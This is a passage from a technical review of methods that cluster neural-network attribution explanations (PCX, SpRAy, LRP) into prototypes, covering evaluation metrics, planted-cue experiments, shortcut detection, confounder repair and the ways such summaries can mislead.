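| Sparseness | 37.1 / 36.6 / 37.0 | 37.1 / 36.6 / 35.5 | 21.0 / 22.8 / 14.0 | 7.1 / 4.9 / 9.8 | 11.4 / 12.2 / 24.0 |
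| Coverage score | 56.4 / 66.5 / 71.3 | 56.2 / 66.3 / 50.8 | 42.3 / 56.5 / 50.2 | 27.5 / 39.5 / 36.1 | 24.8 / 41.6 / 36.1 |
| Outlier detection | 70.9 / 78.8 / 82.8 | 70.4 / 78.3 / 72.9 | 65.6 / 73.3 / 68.2 | 54.3 / 57.7 / 57.3 | 55.8 / 60.8 / 60.2 |

Relevance clearly beats activation on coverage, outlier detection and sparseness, but only slightly on faithfulness. For VGG-16, relevance scores 12.2 on faithfulness and activation scores 11.9. The difference exceeds the standard errors of about 0.07 but is less than 3%. It is small partly because every order of deletion ends with the same empty layer, so the curves can differ only before that point.

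Heydari and colleagues ran a similar test on their flood and car networks. Deleting or inserting channels in order of activation did only slightly better than a random order, while ordering them by LRP relevance with the basic rule did clearly better. But they ranked the channels by each picture's own relevance, so the result supports the concept vectors that go into the clustering, not the prototypes, which they judged by eye.

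Input×Gradient and basic LRP give almost identical scores for VGG-16 and ResNet-18, as expected for networks built from ReLUs. EfficientNet uses a smooth activation function instead, and its coverage scores are 50.8 with Input×Gradient and 71.3 with basic LRP. The mixed LRP rules give cleaner heatmaps by using only positive contributions in the convolutional layers, but they lower the coverage score by 10 to 21 points, so the heatmaps that people find easiest to read are not necessarily the best to cluster.

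### Why stability is not enough

Activations have the highest stability scores and the lowest coverage scores. A method that returned the same vector for every picture would be perfectly stable but useless, and activations are partly like this. In VGG-16 and ResNet-18 they are never negative, and they are spread over most channels. If the sparseness score is one minus the cosine similarity to a vector with equal entries, the VGG-16 score of 7.1 means that a typical prototype is about 22 degrees from that vector. Two such prototypes can be at most 44 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.72, whatever pictures they represent. Relevance vectors have positive and negative entries, so this lower bound does not apply to them.

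*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes a related problem with SHAP, a widely used attribution method based on Shapley values. Repeated runs of SHAP can give different explanations of the same prediction by the same model. These explanations sometimes appeared to agree on measures based on the size of the scores, even when their top-ranked features differed substantially. Cosine similarity has the same weakness. The vectors (0.35, 0.33, 0.32) and (0.32, 0.33, 0.35) have a similarity of 0.997, but the first concept ranks highest in one and the third ranks highest in the other. LRP gives the same answer every time, so variation in PCX comes from the data and the clustering. A reader who looks only at a prototype's top few concepts would still want to know how often those concepts change.

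Small changes to the input can also move a picture to another group. Kroeger and Bindschaedler shifted their portraits by up to 5% of the width and height. The network's accuracy was still 91%, but the pictures stayed in the same group at only about 81% of the layers. Either the network reaches the same answer through different internal computations, or the boundaries between groups are partly arbitrary.

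### Animal classes as stand-ins for strategies

The coverage score comes closest to testing whether members share a strategy, but its "known strategies" are whole classes. Dreyer and colleagues took seven families of animals, such as snakes, primates and terriers. They drew eight random classes from each family, seven times, which gave 49 scores. They fitted prototypes to half of the training pictures and counted how often PCX assigned the other half to the right class. Even activations scored above the 12.5% expected from guessing, so they carried some information.

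A good score shows that the vectors separate predictions known to differ. This is a sensible minimum requirement, since a method that can't separate lions from tigers is unlikely to separate two ways of recognising a lion. The score is also a fair way to compare attribution methods that explain the same outputs.

The score is weaker evidence about strategies within one class, for three reasons. Training pushes a network to tell lions from tigers, but not to separate wolves recognised by their fur from wolves recognised by a fence. Real strategies can also be rare, whereas the classes in the test have similar sizes. Finally, relevance has the same built-in advantage as in the map of feline classes. If two channels each have an activation of 3 for both a tiger picture and a lion picture, slopes of 2 and 1 for "tiger" and 1 and 2 for "lion" still give different relevances, (6, 3) and (3, 6).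 Two strategies for recognising tigers would share the "tiger" output, so some of relevance's lead of 27 to 35 points over maximum activation would probably disappear.

The networks had seen the "held-out" pictures in their own training, which probably makes the test easier. Mislabelled pictures make it harder. For example, ImageNet's "tiger cat" class contains tigers, and PCX would lose points for assigning one to "tiger". The reported standard errors, 0.2 to 0.5 points, understate the uncertainty about new kinds of animals because the draws overlap. The cat family has only 13 classes, so every draw uses all of them, eight as known classes and five as outliers. Pahde and colleagues' planted cues match the real task more closely, since each cue divided a single class.

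### K-means, mixtures and the number of prototypes

Dreyer and colleagues used the same tests to check whether a mixture model improves on k-means enough to justify estimating covariances, which k-means doesn't require. They also tried the mixture's centres with Euclidean distance, to separate the effect of better centres from that of the covariances. The order of the networks is the same as before.

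| Method | Coverage score | Outlier detection |
|---|---|---|
| K-means, Euclidean distance | 55.7 / 62.8 / 66.9 | 69.0 / 76.7 / 77.6 |
| Mixture centres, Euclidean distance | 56.1 / 63.9 / 68.6 | 69.0 / 77.0 / 77.7 |
| Mixture model, likelihood | 56.4 / 66.5 / 71.3 | 70.9 / 78.8 / 82.8 |

The mixture model did better than k-means in every comparison, but by at most 4.4 points, and by only 0.7 on coverage for VGG-16. Most of the gain in outlier detection came from the covariances, which helped especially when there were few prototypes. Choosing between relevance and activation made a much larger difference than choosing the clustering algorithm. For a class with few pictures, where the covariances are unreliable, k-means on relevance vectors looks like a reasonable substitute.

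More prototypes per class raised the coverage, outlier detection and sparseness scores and lowered stability. This is roughly as expected, since a prototype that averages fewer, more similar pictures is less blurred, but there are more ways to divide the same pictures into small groups, and each group contains fewer pictures. The extra detail can be meaningful. With more prototypes, the "space shuttle" class split into shuttles taking off, in flight and standing in halls.

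Faithfulness barely changed with more prototypes, which is surprising, since each picture is then closer to its nearest prototype. It did improve when the researchers measured it by removing only the top 10% of the concepts. They suggest that a specific prototype is better at picking the first few concepts, while a more general one orders the rest better. The 10% test seems more relevant, since people usually read only the top of the list.

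None of these scores can determine how many prototypes to use. With one prototype per picture, every prototype would match its picture perfectly, but the set wouldn't summarise anything. Dreyer and colleagues leave choosing the number automatically to future work. Kroeger and Bindschaedler stop adding groups when their predictions level off, but a short list may still leave out most of what a large network does. When they grouped the activations at four layers of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, they found 28,712 distinct sequences of groups. The 100 most common sequences covered 17% of the pictures, and the 1,000 most common covered 47%.

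### Tests that rule out other explanations

The tests below run roughly from weaker to stronger evidence that a model uses a particular strategy.

| Test | What a good result rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the clustering on other data | The groups are an accident of one sample | The groups return for reasons unrelated to strategy |
| Compare with random groups of the same sizes | Any division of the data would look as good | The groups follow superficial differences between inputs |
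| Plant a cue and look for its group | The method is blind to cues of this kind | It misses subtler cues, or invents other groups |
| Remove the named feature from the input | The feature only accompanies the output | The edit changed something else as well |
| Change the model so that it can't use the feature | The named parts of the model have no influence | The change damaged other computations |

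Planting a cue tests only the method, so even after a strong result on planted cues, a real prototype still needs to be tested with one of the two interventions.

Random groups can produce scores that look like evidence. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) divided 2,000 examples into four groups using routing information and looked for clusters of attention heads within each. The best of the four groups scored 0.191 on the adjusted Rand index, which measures agreement between two groupings and is about 0 by chance. Ten random divisions of the same examples averaged 0.085, because the best of four noisy scores tends to be above zero. The real score is higher than all ten and about three standard deviations above their average. But ten random divisions can't support a p-value below 1/11, or about 9%, so a few hundred would have been more convincing.

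The number of clusters isn't evidence either. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) groups trained models, not single predictions, by their attributions. When the researchers shuffled the labels, so that the models had nothing real to learn, the procedure still returned two groups on average. Models trained on real labels also fell into groups by attribution, but clustering them by predicted probability gave a single group in 97 of 100 splits, so models can differ in their explanations without differing in their predictions. In Rai and colleagues' work on single predictions, random groups also looked meaningful in two of the seven clearest pairs of task variants.

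### Planted cues

Researchers can plant a cue in the training data to get a known answer to compare with the groups, as in GAM's artificial data. They first have to confirm that the network learned the cue. Kroeger and Bindschaedler put a coloured patch on 90% of a set of training pictures, red for cats and blue for dogs. The network was 96.5% accurate on test pictures with the same pattern. Its accuracy was 54%, close to guessing, when the patch colours were random, so it had learned the colours and almost nothing about the animals.

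Nearly all of 10,000 pictures then fell into three groups:

| Pictures | Cats | Dogs | Patch colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | Blue, except for 2 |
| 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | Red, except for 5 |
| 847 | 416 | 431 | A mixture of other colours |

The two large groups follow colour more closely than they follow the animal, so the clustering recovered the strategy. The cue was very easy to find, though, because it was large and simple and affected most of the data. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy recovered the groups almost perfectly when the cue was background brightness, but gave no usable groups when the cue was a person's gender.

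### Changing the input and the model

Cutting the photographer's tag out of a horse picture showed that one classifier depended on it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this kind of test for text. The method doesn't cluster anything, but it could follow a clustering step. A language model proposes patterns that might act as shortcuts and writes each one as a small program that returns true or false for any text. The method keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in the training data and checks them again on held-out data. In MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, the odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" occurs. This correlation is a property of the dataset and doesn't show whether a classifier uses it.

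To test whether the classifier uses a pattern, the program first checks whether the classifier gives the associated label too often on texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. A language model then rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. Code checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the meaning is the same. The pattern counts as used if the probability of the associated label falls significantly on average.

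For BERT, a text classifier from 2018, nine of the ten patterns passed. For RoBERTa, a later version of the same design, six did, and patterns associated with "contradiction" had no such effect. Both classifiers had learned from the same data, so the data alone could not have revealed the difference. On sentiment classification, the test found no patterns in use. When a text contained several patterns, the rewriting model by default removed them together, so a fall in probability may be attributed to the wrong pattern.

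The natural way to test a prototype is to remove the named feature from every member of the group, not only from the displayed picture, and measure how far the model's output falls. If the feature is a fence and removing it lowers the "white wolf" probability by 40 points for half of the members and not at all for the rest, the average fall is 20 points, the same as if every member had lost 20. Only the individual results would show that the group contains two strategies. The result would be more convincing if it were compared with the same edit on wolves from other groups and with an edit of similar size that leaves the fence in place.

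Changing the model instead of the input avoids having to produce a realistic edit, but creates other problems. Setting channels to zero, as in the PCX faithfulness test, can give the later layers activations unlike those in training, so part of the fall may have nothing to do with the concept. Retraining is slower but more useful. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained only the last layer of their classifiers, on data in which the patterns no longer correlated with a label. This raised accuracy by up to 12.6 points on HANS, a test set designed to catch classifiers that rely on shortcuts such as shared words. For sentiment, where the input edits had found no patterns in use, retraining against the candidate patterns did not help. This agreement between input edits and retraining is more persuasive than either result alone.

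### Tests with people

A prototype can pass all of these tests and still give its reader the wrong idea of the model. User studies often measure which explanation people prefer, not whether they understand the model correctly. In the study for *GnnXemplar* (2025), a method that explains networks for graph data, participants saw a text explanation and an example subgraph for the same class. They chose which one they preferred and which one they would rely on to understand or trust the model, and were told there were no right or wrong answers.

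People's preference for an explanation is a poor guide to how well they understand the model. In Achtibat and colleagues' border experiment, the most confident group did little better than guessing. In the share-price study by Eini Porat and colleagues, participants had to recognise the model's own predictions, so their answers could be marked right or wrong. A similar study of prototypes could show one group the prototypes and another the same number of randomly chosen explanations, then ask both what the network will predict if the fence is removed from a picture of a wolf.

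## Where the summaries mislead

People who invent a summary method usually choose the networks and cues they test it on. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender put SpRAy through a harder test, using data where they already knew the right groups. Their study is only partly independent, because both work at the Technical University of Berlin, as does one of SpRAy's inventors, and Bender helped invent the correction method that did best in their comparison.

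They wanted to know whether SpRAy's groups are accurate enough to repair a network. Most of the repair methods they compared need a label for each picture that says which form of the confounder it has, and such labels rarely exist. SpRAy can supply them without anyone labelling thousands of pictures one by one. The study used five datasets with two categories each:

| Dataset | What the network should recognise | Confounder |
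|---|---|---|
| Squares | Whether a small red square is dark or bright | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Whether a celebrity is smiling | Opacity of a watermark that is in every picture |
| CelebA Blond | Whether a celebrity is blond | The person's gender |
| Camelyon17 | Whether tissue contains breast cancer | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Whether an ovarian follicle has started to grow | Size of the follicle |

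Every dataset except Follicles, a real collection of 1,507 pictures, had two versions of 1,000 pictures each. In the symmetric version, 98% of one category had one form of the cue and 98% of the other had the opposite form. This left ten exceptions in each category, eight for training and two for validation. In the asymmetric version, one category had ten exceptions and the other was split evenly between the two forms.

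The networks learned the cues. On symmetric Squares, the network got 97.5% of the validation pictures right but only 51.1% of those in a test set with equal numbers of every combination.

### How accurate the groups were

Delzer and Bender calculated relevance at various layers, ran SpRAy with many settings and drew groups by hand on two-dimensional maps. The table shows their accuracy for the rare groups as numbers of pictures instead of percentages.

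| Dataset version | True size of rare groups | Size found with SpRAy | Correct members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 10 and 10 | 10 and 11 | 10 and 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 10 and 10 | 30 and 12 | 6 and 7 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 10 | No usable groups | |
| Blond, both versions | 10 and 10; 10 | No usable groups | |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 10 and 10 | Usable in one category: 11 | 8 |
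| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Follicles | 125 and 114 | 92 and 145 | 70 and 92 |

Small group size alone doesn't explain the failures. SpRAy found almost all the exceptions in Squares, although they made up only 2% of a category. In asymmetric Camelyon17, it did worst in the category split equally between the two hospitals, where about a third of the labels were wrong.

Delzer and Bender conclude that the explanations inside a group need to resemble one another and differ from those outside it. Background brightness meets this condition, but gender does not, because a network can infer it from a beard, make-up, hairstyle or chin shape, and the relevance can fall on a different feature in each picture. Ten varied faces may therefore share no pattern. Opacity and follicle size are also a problem because they vary continuously. The researchers divided each range at a threshold,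 but the explanations need not change sharply there.

The successes also somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers knew which cue they were looking for and could keep adjusting the settings until it appeared. They doubt that someone without this knowledge would get the same groups. The choice of layer mattered most. The best layer was in the middle of the network for Squares and near the end for most of the other datasets.

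### What wrong labels cost

Four of the repair methods use the labels. The table gives each method's accuracy in per cent, averaged first over the four combinations of category and cue and then over the five dataset versions with usable SpRAy labels. The uncorrected networks averaged 63.7.

| Method | How it uses the labels | True labels | SpRAy labels | Largest loss on one dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
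| DFR | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | 69.6 | 65.7 | 6.6 |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight in training to groups with large errors | 71.0 | 70.2 | 5.7 |
| P-ClArC | Removes the cue's direction from the activations | 77.6 | 74.3 | 9.0 |
| RR-ClArC | Retrains with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction | 79.1 | 75.8 | 11.7 |

The modest average loss leaves out the four dataset versions for which SpRAy did not give usable labels. Much of the variation also seems to be luck. On symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC scored 7.2 points higher with SpRAy's almost perfect labels than with the true ones. P-ClArC lost 9 points on asymmetric Squares, where the labels were also nearly perfect. With only two validation pictures in each rare group, the researchers could not reliably tell which version of a repaired network was best.

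Wrong labels can make this choice worse. For symmetric Smiling, one of the twenty RR-ClArC versions that looked best on the validation pictures would have done about as well as the best version with true labels, but the mislabelled pictures led to the choice of a worse one. On Follicles, RR-ClArC with SpRAy labels lowered the network's accuracy from 72.5% before the repair to 68.8%.

A fifth method, CFKD, averaged 85.0% on the same five versions without any group labels. It alters pictures until the network changes its answer, and a teacher marks the alterations that changed only the confounder. The network then trains on the marked pictures with their original labels. In practice the teacher would be a human expert, but here it was a second network trained on balanced data, so CFKD had help other than group labels. CFKD did not improve results on asymmetric Camelyon17, and the researchers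 could not explain why.

### Rare strategies and missing ones

A small set of examples can disappear into a larger group even when their explanations are distinctive. K-means minimises the total squared distance from explanations to their group centres, and a handful of explanations adds little to that total. Suppose 990 explanations give a concept relevances spread evenly from 0 to 10, and ten others give it 20. If k-means makes two groups, isolating the ten leaves a total of about 8,250. Splitting the large group at 5 and putting the ten with the upper half leaves about 3,600, so k-means splits the common strategy and gives the rare one no group of its own.

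With three groups, the best solution does isolate the ten, with a total of about 2,060 compared with 2,200 for cutting the large group into thirds. Using more groups therefore helps, as it did with the cats in cartons, but it also cuts common strategies into arbitrary pieces. A check that takes less work is to keep few groups and look at the explanations furthest from their centres. In the two-group solution, the ten lie about 12 from their centre and no other explanation lies more than 3 away. Neither step helps much when a cue moves around so much that its pooled heatmaps don't resemble one another.

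Some strategies are missing from the summaries because no example in the data triggers them. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that their fully trained Breakout network did not restart the game after losing a ball, which requires pressing the "fire" button. It had learned to do so early in training but rarely needed to later. Clustering the heatmaps from a recording in which it never lost a ball would not reveal this flaw. Similarly, Delzer and Bender took pictures from only two of the four hospitals in Camelyon17, so their groups can't show what the network would do with the colours from the other two.

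The remedy is to add inputs that would trigger the suspected strategy, such as the sports car with a photographer's tag. Programs that alter pictures, like the one in CFKD, can help identify what to add. In one of Delzer and Bender's examples, the program had to turn a "not smiling" picture into a "smiling" one, and it made the watermark more opaque without changing the mouth. But its image generator had learned from the same biased pictures as the network, so it is unlikely to produce a cue that never occurs in them.

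### Groups in data that has none

K-means always returns the requested number of groups. Suppose the relevances of "feather" and "water" form a single round, bell-shaped cloud with a spread of 1 in every direction. With two groups, k-means cuts the cloud in half with a line through the middle. The two centres are 1.6 apart, and the spread within each half, measured along the line between the centres, is only 0.6. A reader who saw these figures could easily conclude that the network has two strategies.

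The total squared distance also falls by 32%, by 54% with three groups and by 64% with four, so falls of this size are not evidence of groups.

When k-means splits a single round cloud of explanations in two, the cut could run in any direction, so repeating the analysis on other data would probably put it elsewhere and expose the mistake. Repeating the analysis doesn't expose the mistake in a long, thin cloud, because k-means cuts it across the middle every time. A better check is to project the explanations onto the line joining the two cluster centres and count how many fall at each point. Two real groups leave a dip near the boundary between them, whereas a single cloud is most crowded there.

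The procedure for choosing the number of groups must also allow for there being only one. An eigengap can indicate a single group, but the clustering step that follows may still split the data. In Lapuschkin and colleagues' analysis, the eigenvalues for the neural network's horse heatmaps indicated one main cluster, but the clustering still divided the heatmaps into several labelled groups. The labels seemed to reflect how clearly a horse and rider dominated the picture. This variation may be real, but the eigenvalues give no reason to treat the groups as separate strategies.

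### Similar inputs, same rule

Explanations can form real groups even if the network applies one fixed rule to every input. Suppose a linear model's score is 2 × mane + 1 × rider. One set of pictures has a mane value near 5 and a rider value near 1, and another set has the reverse. The relevances are about (10, 1) for the first set and (2, 5) for the second, which form two tight, well-separated groups. The model has two strategies in the sense that it relies mostly on manes for the first set and on riders for the second. But it weighs both features identically in every picture, so the groups come entirely from differences between the pictures.

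Clustering the inputs as well as the explanations is a useful check, because if the two sets of groups match, the explanations may have added nothing. The Fisher-vector classifier's horse heatmaps passed this check, since clustering the pictures themselves did not reveal the photographer's tag. Explaining a second network on the same pictures is another good check, because any difference between the two networks' groups must come from the networks or the attribution method.

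When SpRAy groups pictures by a feature they share, the network may or may not be using that feature. SpRAy sometimes grouped Delzer and Bender's pictures by features that the researchers had not intended. A few Camelyon17 pictures from one hospital have a black bar across them, and in the symmetric version these pictures all happened to show healthy tissue. The bar stood out so strongly that SpRAy grouped the pictures by it and missed the colour cast. In CelebA Blond, the groups followed the background colour. The network may have learned either feature as a second confounder, or the pictures may simply look alike. Delzer and Bender had no labels for these features and did not investigate them. Removing the bar and measuring the change in the output would help to show whether the network uses it.

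### Errors from the attribution method

Clustering passes on whatever the attribution method gets wrong. Maeß, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, describe two opposite kinds of error. For one input, they arrange a method's explanations of all the outputs in a table, which gives the share of each output that goes to each feature. Two invented methods illustrate the extremes:

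| Feature | Noisy method, "dog" | Noisy method, "cat" | Flat method, "dog" | Flat method, "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every column adds up to 1, so both methods satisfy LRP's conservation law. The noisy method turns a "dog" score of 1 into large relevances of opposite sign. Such relevances can vary widely for reasons unrelated to the prediction, which would split one strategy across several groups. The flat method gives the same explanation for "dog" as for "cat", so its explanations contain no information about the output.

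Maeß and colleagues measure the two errors with the table's singular values, which describe how much the table can stretch or shrink a set of output scores. These values are 5 and 1 for the noisy method and 1 and 0 for the flat one. A large first value indicates instability. If all the others are zero, every output gets the same explanation apart from its scale, and normalising the vectors removes that difference too.

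One setting of LRP, called γ, moves the method between these extremes. A higher γ gives more weight to positive contributions, and γ = 0 is the basic rule. Maeß and colleagues prove that a layer can enlarge the total absolute relevance by at most a factor of

$$1 + \frac{2c}{1 - c + \gamma}$$

where $c$ is the largest ratio of negative to positive contributions for any unit in the layer. If $c$ is 0.5, the limit is 3 with γ = 0 and 1.67 with γ = 1. Over ten such layers, the limits multiply to about 59,000 and 165. These are worst cases, but in their account low settings of γ do give noisy heatmaps. Dreyer and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since LRP rules that favour positive contributions gave more stable prototypes and lower coverage scores.

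Adversarial attacks can also manipulate explanation methods, as Maeß and colleagues note. Someone who wanted to hide a cue from an auditor could in principle use such an attack to keep it out of the heatmaps, and therefore out of the summary.

Choosing a method by its faithfulness score is hard because researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output after removing the top features, and sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those features. Suppose a network answers "horse" if it finds either a horse or a tag, and a picture contains both. An explanation that names only the tag has perfect sufficiency, because the tag alone preserves the answer, but its comprehensiveness is zero, because the network still finds the horse when the tag is removed.

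Removing a feature also means putting something in its place, such as black pixels or a blur. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that this choice strongly affects how attribution methods rank. For example, replacing pixels with black can't show how important a black horse is. On tabular data, *AGOP-IxG* (2026) found that no attribution method was best in every situation it tested.

One response is to test the attribution method on a model for which the correct attributions are known in advance. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides small hand-built models with matching synthetic data for this purpose. Passing such tests doesn't guarantee good results on a large network, but failing one is a reason to avoid the method. Repeating the whole summary with a second attribution method is also worthwhile, given how differently three methods divided the mushrooms. The second method must differ in substance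 from the first. Agreement between basic LRP and Input×Gradient on a ReLU network means little, because the two are almost the same calculation.

### Too few examples for the spread

PCX needs a covariance matrix for every prototype, and Dreyer and colleagues list its instability with few data points as a limitation. For 512 concepts, one prototype has the following parameters:

| Part of the prototype | Parameters |
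|---|---|
| Centre | 512 |
| Spread of each concept | 512 |
| Relationship between each pair of concepts | 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 |
| Total | 131,840 |

The bird dataset CUB-200 has 5,994 training pictures for 200 species, or about 30 per species. Thirty vectors of 512 entries contain 15,360 numbers, far fewer than the parameters to be estimated. Thirty points also vary in at most 29 independent directions around their average. The estimated spread in the other 483 directions is zero, so the covariance matrix has no inverse and the density is undefined. Adding prototypes makes the shortage worse because they divide the same pictures among them.

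Programs usually avoid this by adding a small constant to every variance, but the result then depends on that constant. If the constant is one millionth, the spread in an empty direction becomes 0.001. A new prediction that differs from the centre by 0.01 in that direction is then ten spreads away, which lowers its log-likelihood by 50. An ordinary bird could look like an extreme outlier only because there were too few pictures.

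PCX nevertheless detected unrelated pictures well on CUB-200, and using the covariances helped slightly. Spotting a bedroom may not require an accurate covariance, since a bedroom probably differs from the birds in many of the empty directions. Describing how one species' predictions normally vary requires a more accurate one.

A simpler model needs less data. If it ignores the relationships between concepts, it has only 512 spreads to estimate, one per concept, and thirty pictures are enough to estimate each to within about 13%. However, it can't detect unusual combinations of concepts. Sharing one covariance matrix among all 200 species lets almost 6,000 pictures contribute to it, but assumes that the species all vary in the same way.

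### Maps and names

People often judge groups of explanations by looking at a map made with t-SNE or a similar algorithm, UMAP. A flat map generally cannot preserve all the distances between explanations. If four strategies each rely on a different concept, their vectors are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on, and every pair is 1.41 apart. At most three points in a plane can be equally far from one another, so the map has to show some of the four as closer than others. t-SNE also adjusts its scale around each point so that all points have roughly the same number of effective neighbours. This enlarges dense groups and shrinks loose ones, so the size of a cluster on the map is a poor guide to how varied its members are.

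Different maps of the same data can suggest different numbers of strategies. For symmetric Squares, Delzer and Bender found that UMAP tended to separate the groups more sharply but broke the large one into several pieces. t-SNE usually arranged the pictures smoothly by background brightness, with a less distinct boundary between the groups. They recommend comparing several maps drawn with different settings. Measuring distances and group sizes in the original vectors also helps.

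In SpRAy, agreement between the t-SNE map and the cluster labels doesn't necessarily confirm the labels. t-SNE can use the same neighbour graph as the clustering, and Lapuschkin and colleagues mention a known mathematical connection between the two techniques, so the map and the labels will often agree even if the graph is misleading.

A person has to judge what the members of a group have in common, and Kroeger and Bindschaedler acknowledge that their method depends on visual inspection for this. PCX illustrates a prototype with the training picture closest to its centre, which is the most typical member by design. If 30% of the pictures in a "fence" group contained no fence, one chosen at random would still show a fence 70% of the time, and the closest one would be even more likely to. Twenty random members would all show fences less than 0.1% of the time, so a random sample is a better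 basis for naming the group.

Even experts who know the intended answer can be unsure what a group represents. In Follicles, only 63% of the pictures in one SpRAy group had the intended cue. Delzer and Bender thought the groups roughly followed follicle size, but they could not rule out that SpRAy had found a different correlation. One way to test a group's name is to give it to someone who hasn't seen the group and ask them to pick out its members from a mixed set of new pictures. If they can't, the name doesn't describe what the members share.
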